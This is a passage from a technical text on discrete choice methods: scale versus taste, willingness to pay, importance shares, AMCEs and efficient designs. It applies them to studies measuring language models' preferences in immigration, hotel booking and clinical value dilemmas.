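"Large" is judged against a chi-squared distribution. With $K$ coefficients, the separate fits estimate $2K$ numbers and the joint fit $K + 1$, so the first comparison has $K - 1$ degrees of freedom. The second comparison has one. Jin and colleagues used a version of the test on the answers of 198 people in Beijing, who chose between car, taxi, public transport and shared vehicle. The weights did not differ significantly between questions that showed the mode of travel as a heading and questions that listed it among the attributes.

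*Taste or Scale?* (2026) applied the test to 500 simulated patients and 500 simulated caregivers, who had the same weights for features of a cancer treatment but different amounts of noise. The test statistic was 7.9 for a difference in weights, which was not significant, and 134 for a difference in noise. With small samples, though, a non-significant difference in weights is weak evidence that the weights are equal.

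The issue matters for Mao and Zhao's immigration experiment, which repeated an earlier study of people. Mao and Zhao fitted the same logit model to the people's answers and to each language model's. Four of the coefficients are:

| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate degree, compared with no formal education | 0.89 | 2.21 | 2.45 |
| Doctor, compared with janitor | 0.74 | 1.95 | 2.68 |
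| Contract with a US employer, compared with plans to look for work | 0.61 | 2.37 | 4.39 |
| From Iraq, compared with India | −0.63 | −0.09 | 0.36 |

Mao and Zhao report that being a doctor rather than a janitor raises the probability of admission by 34.9 percentage points when people choose, 74.7 when GPT-3.5 chooses and 86.8 when GPT-4 chooses. They conclude that the models favour privileged occupations more strongly than people do, but less noise in the models' choices would also raise these figures. Being a doctor counts for almost the same relative to having a graduate degree with people (0.83 times as much) and with GPT-3.5 (0.88 times). Relative to having more than five years' experience, it counts for less with GPT-3.5 (0.74 times as much) than with people (1.25 times).

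The human answers also come from many respondents with different tastes, and fitting a single set of weights treats those differences as noise. Even when researchers let weights vary between people, they have to separate differences in taste from differences in noise. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes an argument that much of the apparent variation in consumers' weights is a pure scale effect, with all of one person's weights larger or smaller than another's by the same factor.

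Other differences in the table can't come from noise alone. For people, a contract with an employer counts 0.69 times as much as a graduate degree, while for GPT-4 it counts 1.79 times as much. Noise also can't change the sign of the coefficient for Iraqi applicants, which is negative for people and positive for GPT-4.

### Willingness to pay

Ratios of coefficients don't depend on the scale, and if the divisor is the coefficient on price, the ratio is an amount of money:

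$$\text{WTP}_i = -\frac{b_i}{b_{\text{price}}}$$

In raw units, the flat chooser's coefficients are −0.01 for each unit of rent, 0.05 for each square metre and 1 for a courtyard instead of a busy road. An extra square metre is therefore worth 5 a month in rent, and the courtyard is worth 100. The chooser with twice the noise has the same willingness to pay.

Reusens and colleagues ran every dilemma a second time with options A and B swapped. Gemini's coefficient on club access fell by 31 per cent, from 9.94 to 6.83, but its willingness to pay for the club fell by only 15 per cent, from HK$849 to HK$725, so some of the change in the coefficient was evidently a change in scale.

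The comparison of how much the two models value the view is less secure. For the swapped dilemmas, Reusens and colleagues report HK$193 for Llama and HK$241 for Gemini, which would mean Gemini values the view more. But Llama's figure doesn't match the coefficients they print for the same run. Coefficients of 0.53 on the view and −1.65 on price imply about HK$363. The reported HK$193 would follow only if the view's coefficient were 0.28, which is the one printed for the floor. If the coefficients are in the right rows, Llama still values the view more. Either way, Llama's value for the view changed substantially when the options changed places.

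An attribute's estimated value also depends on how the prompt describes it. The standard prompt said that the club offered breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When Reusens and colleagues mentioned only access to the club, Llama's value for it fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Averaged over the two orders, the value fell by almost half in all three models. Adding two sentences about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets nearly doubled Gemini's value for the harbour view and more than quadrupled the other two models' values.

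Reusens and colleagues worry that hotels could manipulate booking assistants. The worry is fair for the sunsets, but breakfast is worth money, and a user would want an assistant to take it into account. The HK$1,874 is best read as a value for the club as described.

Converting the prices to US dollars changed the results less, except that GPT-4o's value for the club was much higher. Gemini's values were fairly stable across three paraphrases of the room descriptions, while Llama's varied so much that some were negative.

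### When the price coefficient is close to zero

Suppose the flat chooser's employer pays the rent, and the weight on low rent drops from 4 to 0.1. Willingness to pay for the courtyard is then 4,000 a month, because calculating it means dividing by that small weight. If the estimated weight had been 0.05, the result would be 8,000, and if it had been −0.05, the result would be −8,000, even though those two estimates predict almost the same choices.

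This happened when Reusens and colleagues gave the models descriptions of the user. One described a business traveller who wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible and whose company was paying for everything. The value of club access rose to HK$9,746 for Llama, HK$12,730 for GPT-4o and HK$92,562 for Gemini. The largest price difference between two rooms in the experiment was HK$1,600, so Gemini's figure extrapolates to nearly 60 times that difference. It shows that price hardly affected Gemini's choices, which is sensible when the company pays, but it is not a reliable estimate of what Gemini would spend.

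The inverse ratio is more useful. By this measure, a HK$1,000 discount counted for about 1 per cent as much as club access. The inverse ratio also changes smoothly when the price coefficient passes through zero.

Showing the models three earlier choices in which the user always took the more expensive room had a similar effect, multiplying the value of the club by 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. When Reusens and colleagues combined these examples with the business traveller, Gemini's price coefficient became positive, which made every willingness-to-pay estimate negative. They left those estimates out and suggested that Gemini had treated a high price as a sign of comfort. The logit model may still describe those choices correctly, but converting its coefficients into money no longer makes sense.

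The other description was of a student travelling on as small a budget as possible. Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so its coefficients had no finite estimates (a case of separation). Llama and GPT-4o chose it in more than 95 per cent of the dilemmas. Most of their money values fell, and Llama's value for club access became −HK$190. The price coefficient still had the expected sign, so the club coefficient was negative, which taken literally means that Llama preferred rooms without club access. A real dislike of the club seems unlikely, because the value rose to HK$181 when Reusens and colleagues added three examples of the student taking the cheaper room.

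These shifts mean that each willingness-to-pay value applies to a model with a particular prompt, so a baseline value describes what the model does for a user it knows nothing about. They don't show that the measure is unreliable, since a good assistant should be more careful with a student's money than with a company's.

Even when the price coefficient is clearly negative, the ratio can be much less certain than either coefficient in it. *Preferences for aspects of antenatal and newborn screening*, a systematic review, found studies that reported such ratios without confidence intervals, apparently on the assumption that the ratio of two significant coefficients must also be significant. In the *Taste or Scale?* simulation, the two groups had the same true values, yet their estimated willingness to pay for an extra month of life differed by about 8,000 Canadian dollars, a nearly significant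 difference (p = 0.054).

### Importance shares and the range of levels

Importance shares can be reported even when a choice experiment has no price attribute, as many don't. An attribute's share is the difference between its highest and lowest part-worths over the levels shown, divided by the sum of these differences for all attributes, so the scale cancels here too. With differences of 4, 2 and 1, the shares are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, or 57, 29 and 14 per cent.

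The shares depend, however, on which levels the researcher chose to show. Suppose that the rents run from 900 to 1,100 instead of 900 to 1,300. The chooser still loses 0.01 for every extra unit of rent, but the largest possible difference is now 200, so the weight over the range shown is 2:

| | Rents from 900 to 1,300 | Rents from 900 to 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights over the range shown | 4, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |
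| Importance shares | 57%, 29%, 14% | 40%, 40%, 20% |
| Value of one more square metre | 5 a month | 5 a month |
| Value of the courtyard | 100 a month | 100 a month |

Rent has gone from twice as important as size to equally important, although the chooser's preferences have not changed. The recovered weights also match those of the third person in the comparison above, whose relative weights did differ. A researcher comparing two studies therefore has to check the ranges before concluding that the choosers differ. Willingness to pay avoids the problem as long as each unit of money has the same value throughout the range.

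Coefficients per standard deviation have the same weakness, because a narrower range has a smaller standard deviation. In the hotel experiment, price's importance share is 44 per cent for Gemini and 22 per cent for Llama. If prices had ranged only from HK$1,600 to HK$2,400 and Gemini had traded off dollars in the same way, its share for price would have been 28 per cent. Comparing the two models' shares is still legitimate, because both models saw the same rooms. The shares measure how much each attribute contributed to each model's choices between those rooms.

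An importance share also doesn't show the direction of a preference. A chooser who always wanted the more expensive room could have the same share for price as one who always wanted the cheaper room. Because a share is never negative, estimation error gives some importance even to an attribute the chooser ignores. This matters most for attributes with many levels and little data, where the highest and lowest estimated part-worths may be far apart by chance.

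### The average marginal component effect

The measures so far depend on a fitted weighted sum. A chooser may follow some other rule, such as deciding on a single attribute or taking the first acceptable option, so Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, defined the average marginal component effect (AMCE) directly in terms of how often the chooser chooses a profile.

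Let $Y$ be 1 if the chooser takes the first flat and 0 otherwise, and let each flat have a rent, size and quiet level of 0 (worst) or 1 (best). The AMCE of rent is

$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{rent}} = \mathbb{E}\big[Y([1, S, Q], [R', S', Q']) - Y([0, S, Q], [R', S', Q'])\big]$$

The first flat's rent changes from the worst level to the best, while its size and quiet ($S$, $Q$) and all the competing flat's attributes ($R'$, $S'$, $Q'$) vary at random. If the researcher has randomised each level independently, the estimated AMCE is the percentage of cheap flats chosen minus the percentage of expensive flats chosen. The chooser with weights of 4, 2 and 1 and standard noise picks 72.7 per cent of the cheap flats and 27.3 per cent of the expensive ones, so the AMCE of low rent is 45 percentage points.

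This is different from the chance that a cheap flat beats an expensive one, which is 95 per cent for this chooser. Half of the competing flats in the AMCE calculation are also cheap, and a low rent is no advantage against those. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2022) report the same confusion between the two quantities in studies of candidates' gender, in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*. The AMCE compares how women and men do against a random opponent, who may be of either sex. Mao and Zhao's figures for doctors and janitors are close to what the logit formula gives for two applicants who differ only in profession, and are not AMCEs in this sense.

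The AMCE of one attribute also depends on how the others vary. When rents vary, the AMCE of quiet is 10 points, because differences in rent determine many of the choices. If every flat had the same rent, it would be 17 points, although the weight of quiet would still be 1. Bansak and colleagues therefore define the AMCE for a particular population of elections, with its own mix of voters and candidates. An AMCE from evenly randomised profiles may not apply to a real market in which large flats are usually expensive.

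### Are AMCEs free of scale?

The AMCE is a difference between two probabilities, so it needs no convention about the variance of the noise. It is tempting to conclude that researchers can compare AMCEs between groups without worrying about scale. The flat chooser is a simple test. The preferences are the same in every row of this table, and only the noise changes:

| Noise | Logit coefficients (rent, size, quiet) | AMCEs in points (rent, size, quiet) |
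|---|---|---|
| None | no finite estimate | 50, 25, 12.5 |
| Standard | 4, 2, 1 | 45, 21, 10 |
| Twice the standard | 2, 1, 0.5 | 36, 17, 8 |
| Ten times the standard | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 10, 5, 2 |

More noise moves every choice probability towards 50% and every AMCE towards zero. AMCEs have an advantage for consistent choosers, including many language models. Doubling the standard noise halves the coefficients but lowers the AMCEs by only about a fifth, and even a chooser with no noise has finite AMCEs. But if the AMCE for rent is 45 points in one group and 36 in another, a researcher still can't tell whether the second group cares less about rent or answers less consistently.

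A measure that depends on noise is appropriate for forecasting how many tenants will take a flat, since real tenants are also inconsistent. It is a poor fit for recovering the rule behind the choices, because the noise then needs to be removed.

### Can an AMCE stand for a preference?

Political scientists disagree about how to interpret an AMCE for a group of people. Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022) showed that a positive AMCE does not mean that a majority prefers that level. Suppose three tenants, all consistent in their choices, choose between flats with three two-level attributes. Two of them prefer an upper floor but use it only to break ties, while the third can't manage stairs and puts the ground floor before everything else. The AMCE of the ground floor is −12.5 percentage points for each of the first two tenants and +50 for the third. The average is about +8 points, although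 two of the three tenants prefer an upper floor.

Bansak and colleagues prove that the AMCE equals an attribute's average effect on a candidate's expected share of the vote, whatever form the voters' preferences take. In a review of 82 articles on elections, they found that vote shares and their individual-level equivalents were by far the most common quantities of interest. According to Bansak and colleagues, Abramson and colleagues concluded that the AMCE is largely uninformative about the questions that interest political scientists. Bansak and colleagues accept the mathematics but reject that conclusion. Candidates almost never differ in only one respect, so the strength of voters' preferences matters as well as the direction. For example, nearly all right-handed voters might prefer a right-handed candidate, other things being equal, but handedness would decide hardly any elections, and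 its AMCE would be close to zero.

Both sides are right about different questions. In the example, if a landlord converts a random upper-floor flat into a ground-floor one, these tenants will choose it more often, as the AMCE predicts. But it would be wrong to report that "tenants prefer the ground floor". Bansak and colleagues add that conjoint studies of the usual size can't estimate the share of people who prefer a given level, because each respondent answers too few questions.

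In a study of one language model, the AMCE can't misrepresent a majority's preferences, but it still averages over the other attributes. If quiet makes the model more likely to choose a large flat and less likely, by the same amount, to choose a small one, the AMCE of quiet may be close to zero even though quiet affects many of the model's choices.

### Matching averages and matching choices

Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, tested how far agreement on averages extends to individual choices. They repeated six published political conjoint studies, which had 13 experimental set-ups in total, using five language models in place of the respondents. They gave each simulated respondent the demographic details of a real one and the same profiles that person had seen.

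For every set-up and model, the simulated and human respondents chose profiles with similar overall shares of each attribute level, but the test of similarity was easy to pass. One requirement was a Hellinger distance below 0.3, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. On rent, the attribute where they differ most, someone who chose between flats by tossing a coin would be only 0.17 away from the chooser with weights of 4, 2 and 1. The other requirement was a correlation of at least 0.7 between the shares of all the levels. Differences in the number of levels can produce that correlation on their own, since a level of a two-level attribute appears in about half of the chosen profiles and a level of a ten-level attribute in about a tenth.

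The models did worse on harder tests. Hung and colleagues compared the distributions of whole chosen profiles and found that all five models differed significantly from people in the studies of climate agreements, immigration and housing. None differed significantly in the study of climate migration, but the researchers warn that the test may miss real differences when there are many possible profiles and few choices of each. No model reached the threshold for predicting individual respondents' choices in any set-up where the researchers could run that test.

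Hung and colleagues explain that a model can estimate the average effect of an applicant's skills correctly and still miss how people trade skills off against country of origin. Similarly, one person choosing between flats might value quiet equally in every flat, while another might value it highly in large flats and not at all in small ones. Their AMCEs for quiet could be the same, but only the second person would be indifferent between a small flat on a busy road and an otherwise identical one on a courtyard.

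The language models' AMCEs often had the same sign as people's but differed in size. In the climate agreements study, the models agreed closely with people on the direction of the effects but were far off on their size. Across the six studies, the typical error was often above 5 points, the median AMCE in a set of 15 highly cited conjoint experiments. The models matched people less well on effects within subgroups than on overall effects, and estimates often differed more between models than sampling error would explain.

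A difference in noise alone could explain part of the error in size, because a language model that answers more consistently than people will have larger AMCEs even if its relative weights are the same. It can't explain errors in sign if the choosers follow a weighted sum. Comparing the ratios of logit coefficients, or running Swait and Louviere's test on the simulated and human answers, would help separate a difference in noise from a difference in preferences.

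## Designing the choice questions

A regression can estimate the weights more or less precisely depending on which flats the researcher compares. The researcher has to choose the attributes, the levels of each attribute, how to pair the flats and how many pairs to use.

### Attributes and levels

An attribute that appears in no question gets no weight, so the list should cover whatever the chooser is likely to consider. Bliemer and Rose (2021), in *Designing and Conducting Stated Choice Experiments*, suggest looking for attributes in earlier studies, focus groups and interviews. Several of the studies they review found that human respondents gave noisier answers when there were more attributes. If the list is too long to show in full, each question can show a subset of the attributes, but the researcher then needs more answers because each one carries less information.

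A chooser can still think about an attribute that the description leaves out. Someone who sees a very low rent and no location may suspect a bad neighbourhood, and the recovered weight on low rent will then be too small. The researcher can prevent this by stating the same location for both flats.

Two levels are enough to estimate a straight-line effect of rent, but detecting a curve takes at least three. Bliemer and Rose recommend round, evenly spaced numbers. They also recommend concrete descriptions, since people disagree about what "medium quality" means. "Faces a courtyard" is therefore better than "fairly quiet". They cite a study in which adding an intermediate level to a two-level attribute made that attribute look more important, so researchers comparing attributes should give them similar numbers of levels where possible.

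A wider range of levels usually gives more precise weights, but it also raises the attribute's importance share, as the rent example showed. The range has to stay realistic. If rents ran from 900 to 5,000, nearly every answer would depend on rent alone, and the researcher would learn little about size or quiet.

### How much one answer reveals

The likelihood shows how much a question can teach. Let $y$ be 1 if the chooser takes flat A and 0 if the chooser takes flat B, and let $p$ be the probability of A under the logit model. The log-likelihood of one answer is

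$$\ell = y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

When the weighted sum $v$ rises slightly, $p$ rises at the rate $p(1-p)$. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the weight $b_i$ therefore simplifies to $(y-p)\,d_i$. Differentiating again, with respect to $b_j$, gives $-p(1-p)\,d_i d_j$. This second derivative measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves, and a sharper curve rules out more candidate weights. Statisticians reverse the sign and call the result the Fisher information:

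$$I = p(1-p)\, d\, d^{\top}$$

Here $d$ is the list of attribute differences, and $d\,d^{\top}$ is the square table with $d_i d_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. The information doesn't depend on the answer $y$, so a researcher with a rough guess at the weights can calculate it before asking any questions. Adding up the information from all the questions and inverting the total gives a table whose diagonal entries are the approximate variances of the recovered weights. The standard errors are the square roots of these variances.

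For the chooser with weights of 4, 2 and 1, some possible questions compare as follows:

| Flat A compared with flat B | Differences (rent, size, quiet) | $P(A)$ | $p(1-p)$ | Information about the weight on rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest, but smallest and noisiest | 1, −1, −1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| Cheapest, but smallest; equally quiet | 1, −1, 0 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 100 cheaper, but 20 m² smaller; equally quiet | 0.25, −0.5, 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.016 |
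| Cheapest, largest and quietest | 1, 1, 1 | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Identical | 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |

The question in the first row carries more than 200 times as much information about the weight on rent as the one in the fourth, where the answer is almost certain. It also carries about 12 times as much as the one in the third, even though that choice is perfectly even. An uncertain answer is therefore not enough to make a question informative. The choice between two identical flats is as uncertain as a choice can be, but the answer gives no information about how the chooser weighs rent, size or quiet. The best questions make the chooser give up a lot of one thing to get a lot of another.

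A question can also be too close to 50–50. If the researcher enlarges all the differences in a question by the same factor, the information grows until the log odds reach about 2.4, a probability of about 0.92. Beyond that point, the information falls because the answer becomes too predictable.

Each answer also gives information about only one combination of the weights. The question in the first row tests whether rent outweighs size and quiet together. Even after asking it a thousand times, the researcher would need other questions to estimate the weights of size and quiet separately.

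### Correlated attributes and dominated pairs

Suppose the researcher copies flats from real listings, where large flats cost more. In the extreme case, every step up in size comes with an equal step up in rent, so $d_{\text{size}} = -d_{\text{rent}}$. The two terms in the weighted sum then add up to $(b_{\text{rent}} - b_{\text{size}})\,d_{\text{rent}}$, so weights of 4 and 2 predict the same answers as weights of 3 and 1, or 10 and 8.

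Real listings are less extreme, but they cause the same problem. A correlation of $r$ between two attribute differences multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by roughly $1/(1-r^2)$. At a correlation of −0.9, the researcher needs more than five times as many questions for the same precision. The difference between the two weights may still be well estimated, but not the weights themselves. Bliemer and Rose warn that a weight can even come out with the wrong sign. If expensive laptops always have more storage and people like storage, the estimated weights may imply that people like high prices. The researcher can fix this by adding cheap laptops with plenty of storage and expensive ones with little.

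Dominated pairs, in which one option is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one, also waste questions, because the answer is usually close to certain. *Simulation in discrete choice models evaluation* (2024) gives this as the reason designs that avoid such pairs have smaller standard errors. Even when the differences are small enough to leave some doubt, the answer doesn't reveal how the chooser trades one attribute for another. If flat A is both cheaper and larger, by a quarter of the range on each attribute, weights of 4 on price and 2 on size predict the same probability as weights of 2 on price and 4 on size.

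However, removing every dominated pair can leave the attribute differences correlated. With two attributes and only the best and worst levels, the only remaining question compares a cheap, small flat with an expensive, large one. The differences are 1 and −1, so rent and size are perfectly correlated and the regression can recover only the difference between their weights. Adding middle levels solves this, because the researcher can then set half the range of rent against the whole range of size in one question and do the reverse in another.

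### Random, orthogonal and efficient designs

The 75 possible flats in the example can form 2,775 different pairs. Researchers choose among them in three main ways.

The simplest design draws each level at random and independently for each flat. Random draws keep the attributes nearly uncorrelated in a large sample and provide enough variety to estimate curves or interactions that nobody planned for. However, *Using discrete choice experiments to measure preferences* notes that random designs need more respondents because some questions are more informative than others. Bliemer and Rose would reserve them for studies with at least about 1,000 respondents.

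An orthogonal design is a fixed set of questions in which every combination of levels of any two attributes appears equally often. Researchers can find such designs in published tables. They were the standard for decades, partly because they give independent estimates of each effect in a linear regression. This independence is lost in logistic regression, where the factor $p(1-p)$ gives some questions more influence than others. Even if the levels are independent, the recovered weights on rent and size for the example chooser have a correlation of about 0.3. Questions in which the two attributes conflict are the most informative about them.

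An efficient design is a set of questions that an algorithm has selected to make the information as large as possible. The usual measure is the D-error:

$$\text{D-error} = \det(F^{-1})^{1/K}$$

where $F$ is the total information and $K$ the number of coefficients. It is a kind of average variance over all the coefficients, so lower is better. Nobody can check every candidate. With 27 possible laptops, Bliemer and Rose count about 147 quadrillion ways to choose just six questions. The software therefore starts from some set of questions and keeps swapping levels or whole questions as long as the D-error falls.

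Because the information depends on $p$, the algorithm needs a guess at the weights. Designers used to assume that all the weights were zero, which implies that the chooser is equally likely to pick any option. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, showed that reasonable non-zero guesses lead to better questions, in which the options are closer to equally attractive, a property they called utility balance. In their examples, utility balance cut the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10 to 50 per cent.

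Utility balance competes with three older principles that *Discrete Choice and Competitive Reactions* (2026), a guide to an R package, still lists: uncorrelated attributes, equal use of every level, and as few attributes as possible on which the options are the same. The D-error accounts for all four on a single scale, so the designer does not have to choose one to prioritise. The guide adds that utility balance holds only trivially when the guessed weights are all zero, since every option then has the same utility.

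Bliemer and Rose compare three designs for studying laptop choices, each with nine questions about processor, storage and price. A standard orthogonal design has a D-error of 0.0287, but in two of its questions one laptop is better on all three attributes. An efficient design that has no such dominated pairs and uses every level equally often reaches 0.0272. Dropping the equal-use requirement lowers the D-error to 0.0225, so about 17 per cent fewer respondents would give the same precision. All three figures are calculated with weights of zero, which means that choosers are assumed to pick at random even in the two dominated questions. With realistic weights, the orthogonal design would probably do worse by comparison.

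The third design has a drawback that the D-error doesn't measure. A design's efficiency depends on the model the researcher assumes, and here the model assumes linear effects. Extreme levels carry the most information under that assumption, so the design shows the middle storage level and the middle price only once each in nine questions. That leaves very little evidence about whether the effects are linear. Extreme levels also make it harder to tell a weighted sum from a lexicographic rule, as the example in the first section showed.

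The gain also shrinks when the guessed weights are wrong. A common remedy is to average the information over a range of plausible weights, as *Simulated Annealing for Model-Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies* (2026) explains. Another is to run a pilot study on about a tenth of the sample and use its estimates as the guess. Bliemer and Rose recommend guessing weights at or near zero when no better information is available.

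Some researchers go further and choose each question based on the chooser's earlier answers. This can distort the weights, because errors in the early answers influence which questions come later. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (2004) proves for a simple case with two features that adaptively choosing questions for balance biases the estimates upwards, with a proportionally larger bias for the smaller weight.

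When a language model can easily answer thousands of questions, independent random draws are usually the best choice. Uninformative questions do little harm, and the variety helps with later checks on the model. An efficient design makes more sense when answers are scarce, as they are with physicians. An orthogonal design is still reasonable for a small study with two or three levels per attribute and no obvious dominated pairs.

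### How many questions

Each choice between two options gives one comparison, so a regression with three weights and a position term needs at least four different questions. Bliemer and Rose suggest using two or three times that minimum. This makes it possible to estimate the weights, but doesn't guarantee that the estimates will be precise.

The information formula gives a limit on precision. Suppose that each attribute runs from 0 to 1 and that the researcher draws every level uniformly and independently. The difference between two such draws has an average square of 1/6. Since $p(1-p)$ is never more than 1/4, one choice adds on average at most 1/24 to the information about a weight. After $n$ choices,

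$$\text{standard error} \geq \sqrt{\frac{24}{n}}$$

The standard error of every weight is at least about 0.69 with 50 choices and at least about 0.24 with 400. Halving the standard error takes four times as many choices.

The limit is optimistic because it assumes that every choice is a coin toss. For the chooser with weights of 4, 2 and 1, the standard errors on rent, size and quiet would be about 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 after 50 choices. The researcher could tell that rent matters but not whether quiet does. After 400 choices, the standard errors would be about 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, small enough to rank the three attributes with some confidence. Using only the best and worst levels would cut the standard error on quiet by about a quarter but hardly change the one on rent, because rent decides most of those choices.

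Plunkett and colleagues' experiment used 50 decisions in each of 100 settings. With that many decisions, the estimated weights for any one setting are rough, but a pattern across all 100 can still be clear.

### Tables and text

If the options are tables of attributes, the researcher knows exactly how they differ on each attribute. But people rarely choose from tables, and many of the most important decisions for language models, such as what to advise a patient, are described in prose. Prose options are more natural, but they create two problems.

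When options are described in text, someone has to score their attributes as numbers. A listing might describe a flat as "tucked away behind the church, five minutes from the tram". One coder may score it as quiet, and another may score it as noisy because of the church bells. Random errors of this kind usually pull the estimated weight on quietness towards zero. If quiet flats also tend to be small, part of the effect of quietness will show up in the weight on size.

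Text also contains attributes that are not on the researcher's list, such as the tram and the cosy tone. If listings for quiet flats tend to have a warmer tone, the weight on quiet will include the effect of the tone. An unlisted attribute that is unrelated to the others does less harm, but in a logistic regression it still acts as noise and shrinks all the weights.

A compromise is to fix the levels first and then write the text around them. The researcher knows which differences were intended, though the wording can still affect the choices, as in the example of the hotel club's breakfast.

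### Clinical dilemmas coded by value

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to medical advice written as text. It used VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 clinical dilemmas with two possible recommendations each. In one, clinicians must decide whether to keep a very premature baby with severe brain haemorrhages on a ventilator, as the parents wish, or move to comfort care.

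The attributes are four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding foreseeable harm) and justice (treating people fairly and balancing individual and public goods). Each recommendation has a tag for each value: 1 if the recommendation promotes the value, −1 if it violates the value and 0 if it is neutral. Attribute differences therefore range from −2 to 2. The choosers did not see the tags.

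OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from examples in the medical literature. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, often because the decision depended on clinical evidence rather than values. They edited 24 of the 50 cases they kept. A set of rules enforced the design principles above by requiring that every case involve at least two values, that the recommendations never both promote or both violate the same value, and that neither recommendation be better on every value.

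Twelve language models answered each case ten times in the role of an experienced physician, at a temperature of 1. They replied in free text, from which a smaller model extracted the recommendation. Twenty-five US physicians answered each case once. Chandak and colleagues then fitted a separate regression for each chooser, and one for the physicians' pooled votes:

$$\ln\frac{P(1)}{P(2)} = \sum_v w_v \Delta_v$$

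where $\Delta_v$ is the difference between the two recommendations' tags on value $v$. The formula has no position term, because they had randomised the order of the recommendations. For the language models, however, they did this only once per case. A model's preference for the first recommendation would affect all ten of its answers to a case and would not cancel out exactly over 50 cases.

To turn the weights into shares that add up to 1, they used a softmax:

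$$\pi_v = \frac{e^{w_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{w_u/T}}, \qquad T = 0.262$$

They chose $T$ by simulating 500 choosers with known priorities, ranging from nearly equal to concentrated on one value, and having each answer every case 100 times. They then refitted the weights and picked the $T$ that best reproduced the known priorities. The table below shows the resulting profiles in per cent. The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the physicians' pooled profile, which is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no overlap.

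| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Distance from physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 44 | 29 | 15 | 13 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31 | 36 | 22 | 11 | 0.016 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 33 | 21 | 24 | 0.043 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 29 | 16 | 11 | 45 | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 46 | 16 | 26 | 0.094 |
| Ernie 4.5 VL | 17 | 27 | 16 | 40 | 0.095 |
| GLM 4.6 | 11 | 52 | 15 | 22 | 0.108 |
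| Qwen 3 Max | 19 | 67 | 6 | 8 | 0.109 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 | 22 | 53 | 5 | 0.128 |
| Kimi K2 | 7 | 59 | 17 | 18 | 0.149 |
| Sonar Pro | 13 | 16 | 32 | 39 | 0.150 |
| Grok 4 | 8 | 43 | 9 | 40 | 0.167 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 14 | 0.176 |

Physicians gave autonomy the most weight, but none of the models did. For ten of the twelve models and 11 of the 25 physicians, equal weights fitted the choices significantly worse than separate weights for each attribute. The models' results may overstate the evidence against equal weights, because the test treats ten nearly identical answers to the same case as independent. Repeating a case makes it more certain how a model answers that case, but doesn't test a new trade-off.

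The models' recommendations also varied far less from run to run than the physicians' did from one physician to another. The typical model gave the same recommendation in at least nine out of ten runs on 82 per cent of cases. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither recommendation got more than 70 per cent of the physicians' votes.

The softmax shares are harder to interpret than ordinary importance shares because the softmax turns the gap between two weights into a ratio, which makes the shares depend on the scale of the weights. GPT-5.2's share for beneficence is 11 times its share for autonomy. For a model with the same relative weights and twice the noise, the ratio would be 3.3.

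Large shares can also come from small weights. The shares imply that GPT-5.2's weights on beneficence and autonomy differ by only about 0.63. If a case's four tag differences add up to zero, these weights give the favoured recommendation a probability of at most about 0.8. Yet GPT-5.2 was at least 90 per cent consistent on 80 per cent of the cases. Its answers therefore probably depended in large part on something other than the four tags, such as clinical details that the coding leaves out.

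The coding was uncertain. Eight physicians tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, and any two of them agreed on 59 per cent of tags. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.527. Most disagreements were about whether a recommendation affected a value, rather than the direction of the effect. These physicians had all helped to build or approve the cases, so outsiders might agree less.

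When Chandak and colleagues refitted the weights with the new tags, the most important value stayed the same for only six of the twelve models, and the full ranking of values for only two. Just 38 of the 400 tags had changed, because the researchers kept the original tag wherever the physicians had no majority. The order of the models by distance from the physicians was more stable, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.79. Claims about which value is most important for a model are therefore much less reliable than claims about which of two models is further from the physicians.

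Chandak and colleagues conclude that most of the language models fall within the range of physicians. Eight of the twelve were within the distance from the pooled profile that covers 95 per cent of individual physicians. But each physician's profile is estimated from 50 single answers, so part of the spread among physicians is estimation error, which makes the test easier to pass. A hierarchical model, which pulls noisy individual estimates towards the group average, put eight of the twelve language models outside the physicians' range with a probability of at least 0.88, so it remains unclear how unusual the language models are.

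A model's profile can also change between versions. In July 2026 Chandak and colleagues repeated the study with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its share for autonomy was 12 per cent, about twice that of GPT-5.2, and its share for justice fell from 14 to 6 per cent. Its distance from the physicians was 0.141, just inside the limit of 0.147 that GPT-5.2 had exceeded.

### Features that the survey left out

VALUEPRISM's coding leaves out whatever the four values don't capture. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured how much such omissions can matter when people judge chatbot answers. They used PRISM, a public dataset unrelated to VALUEPRISM, in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. In each conversation, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100.

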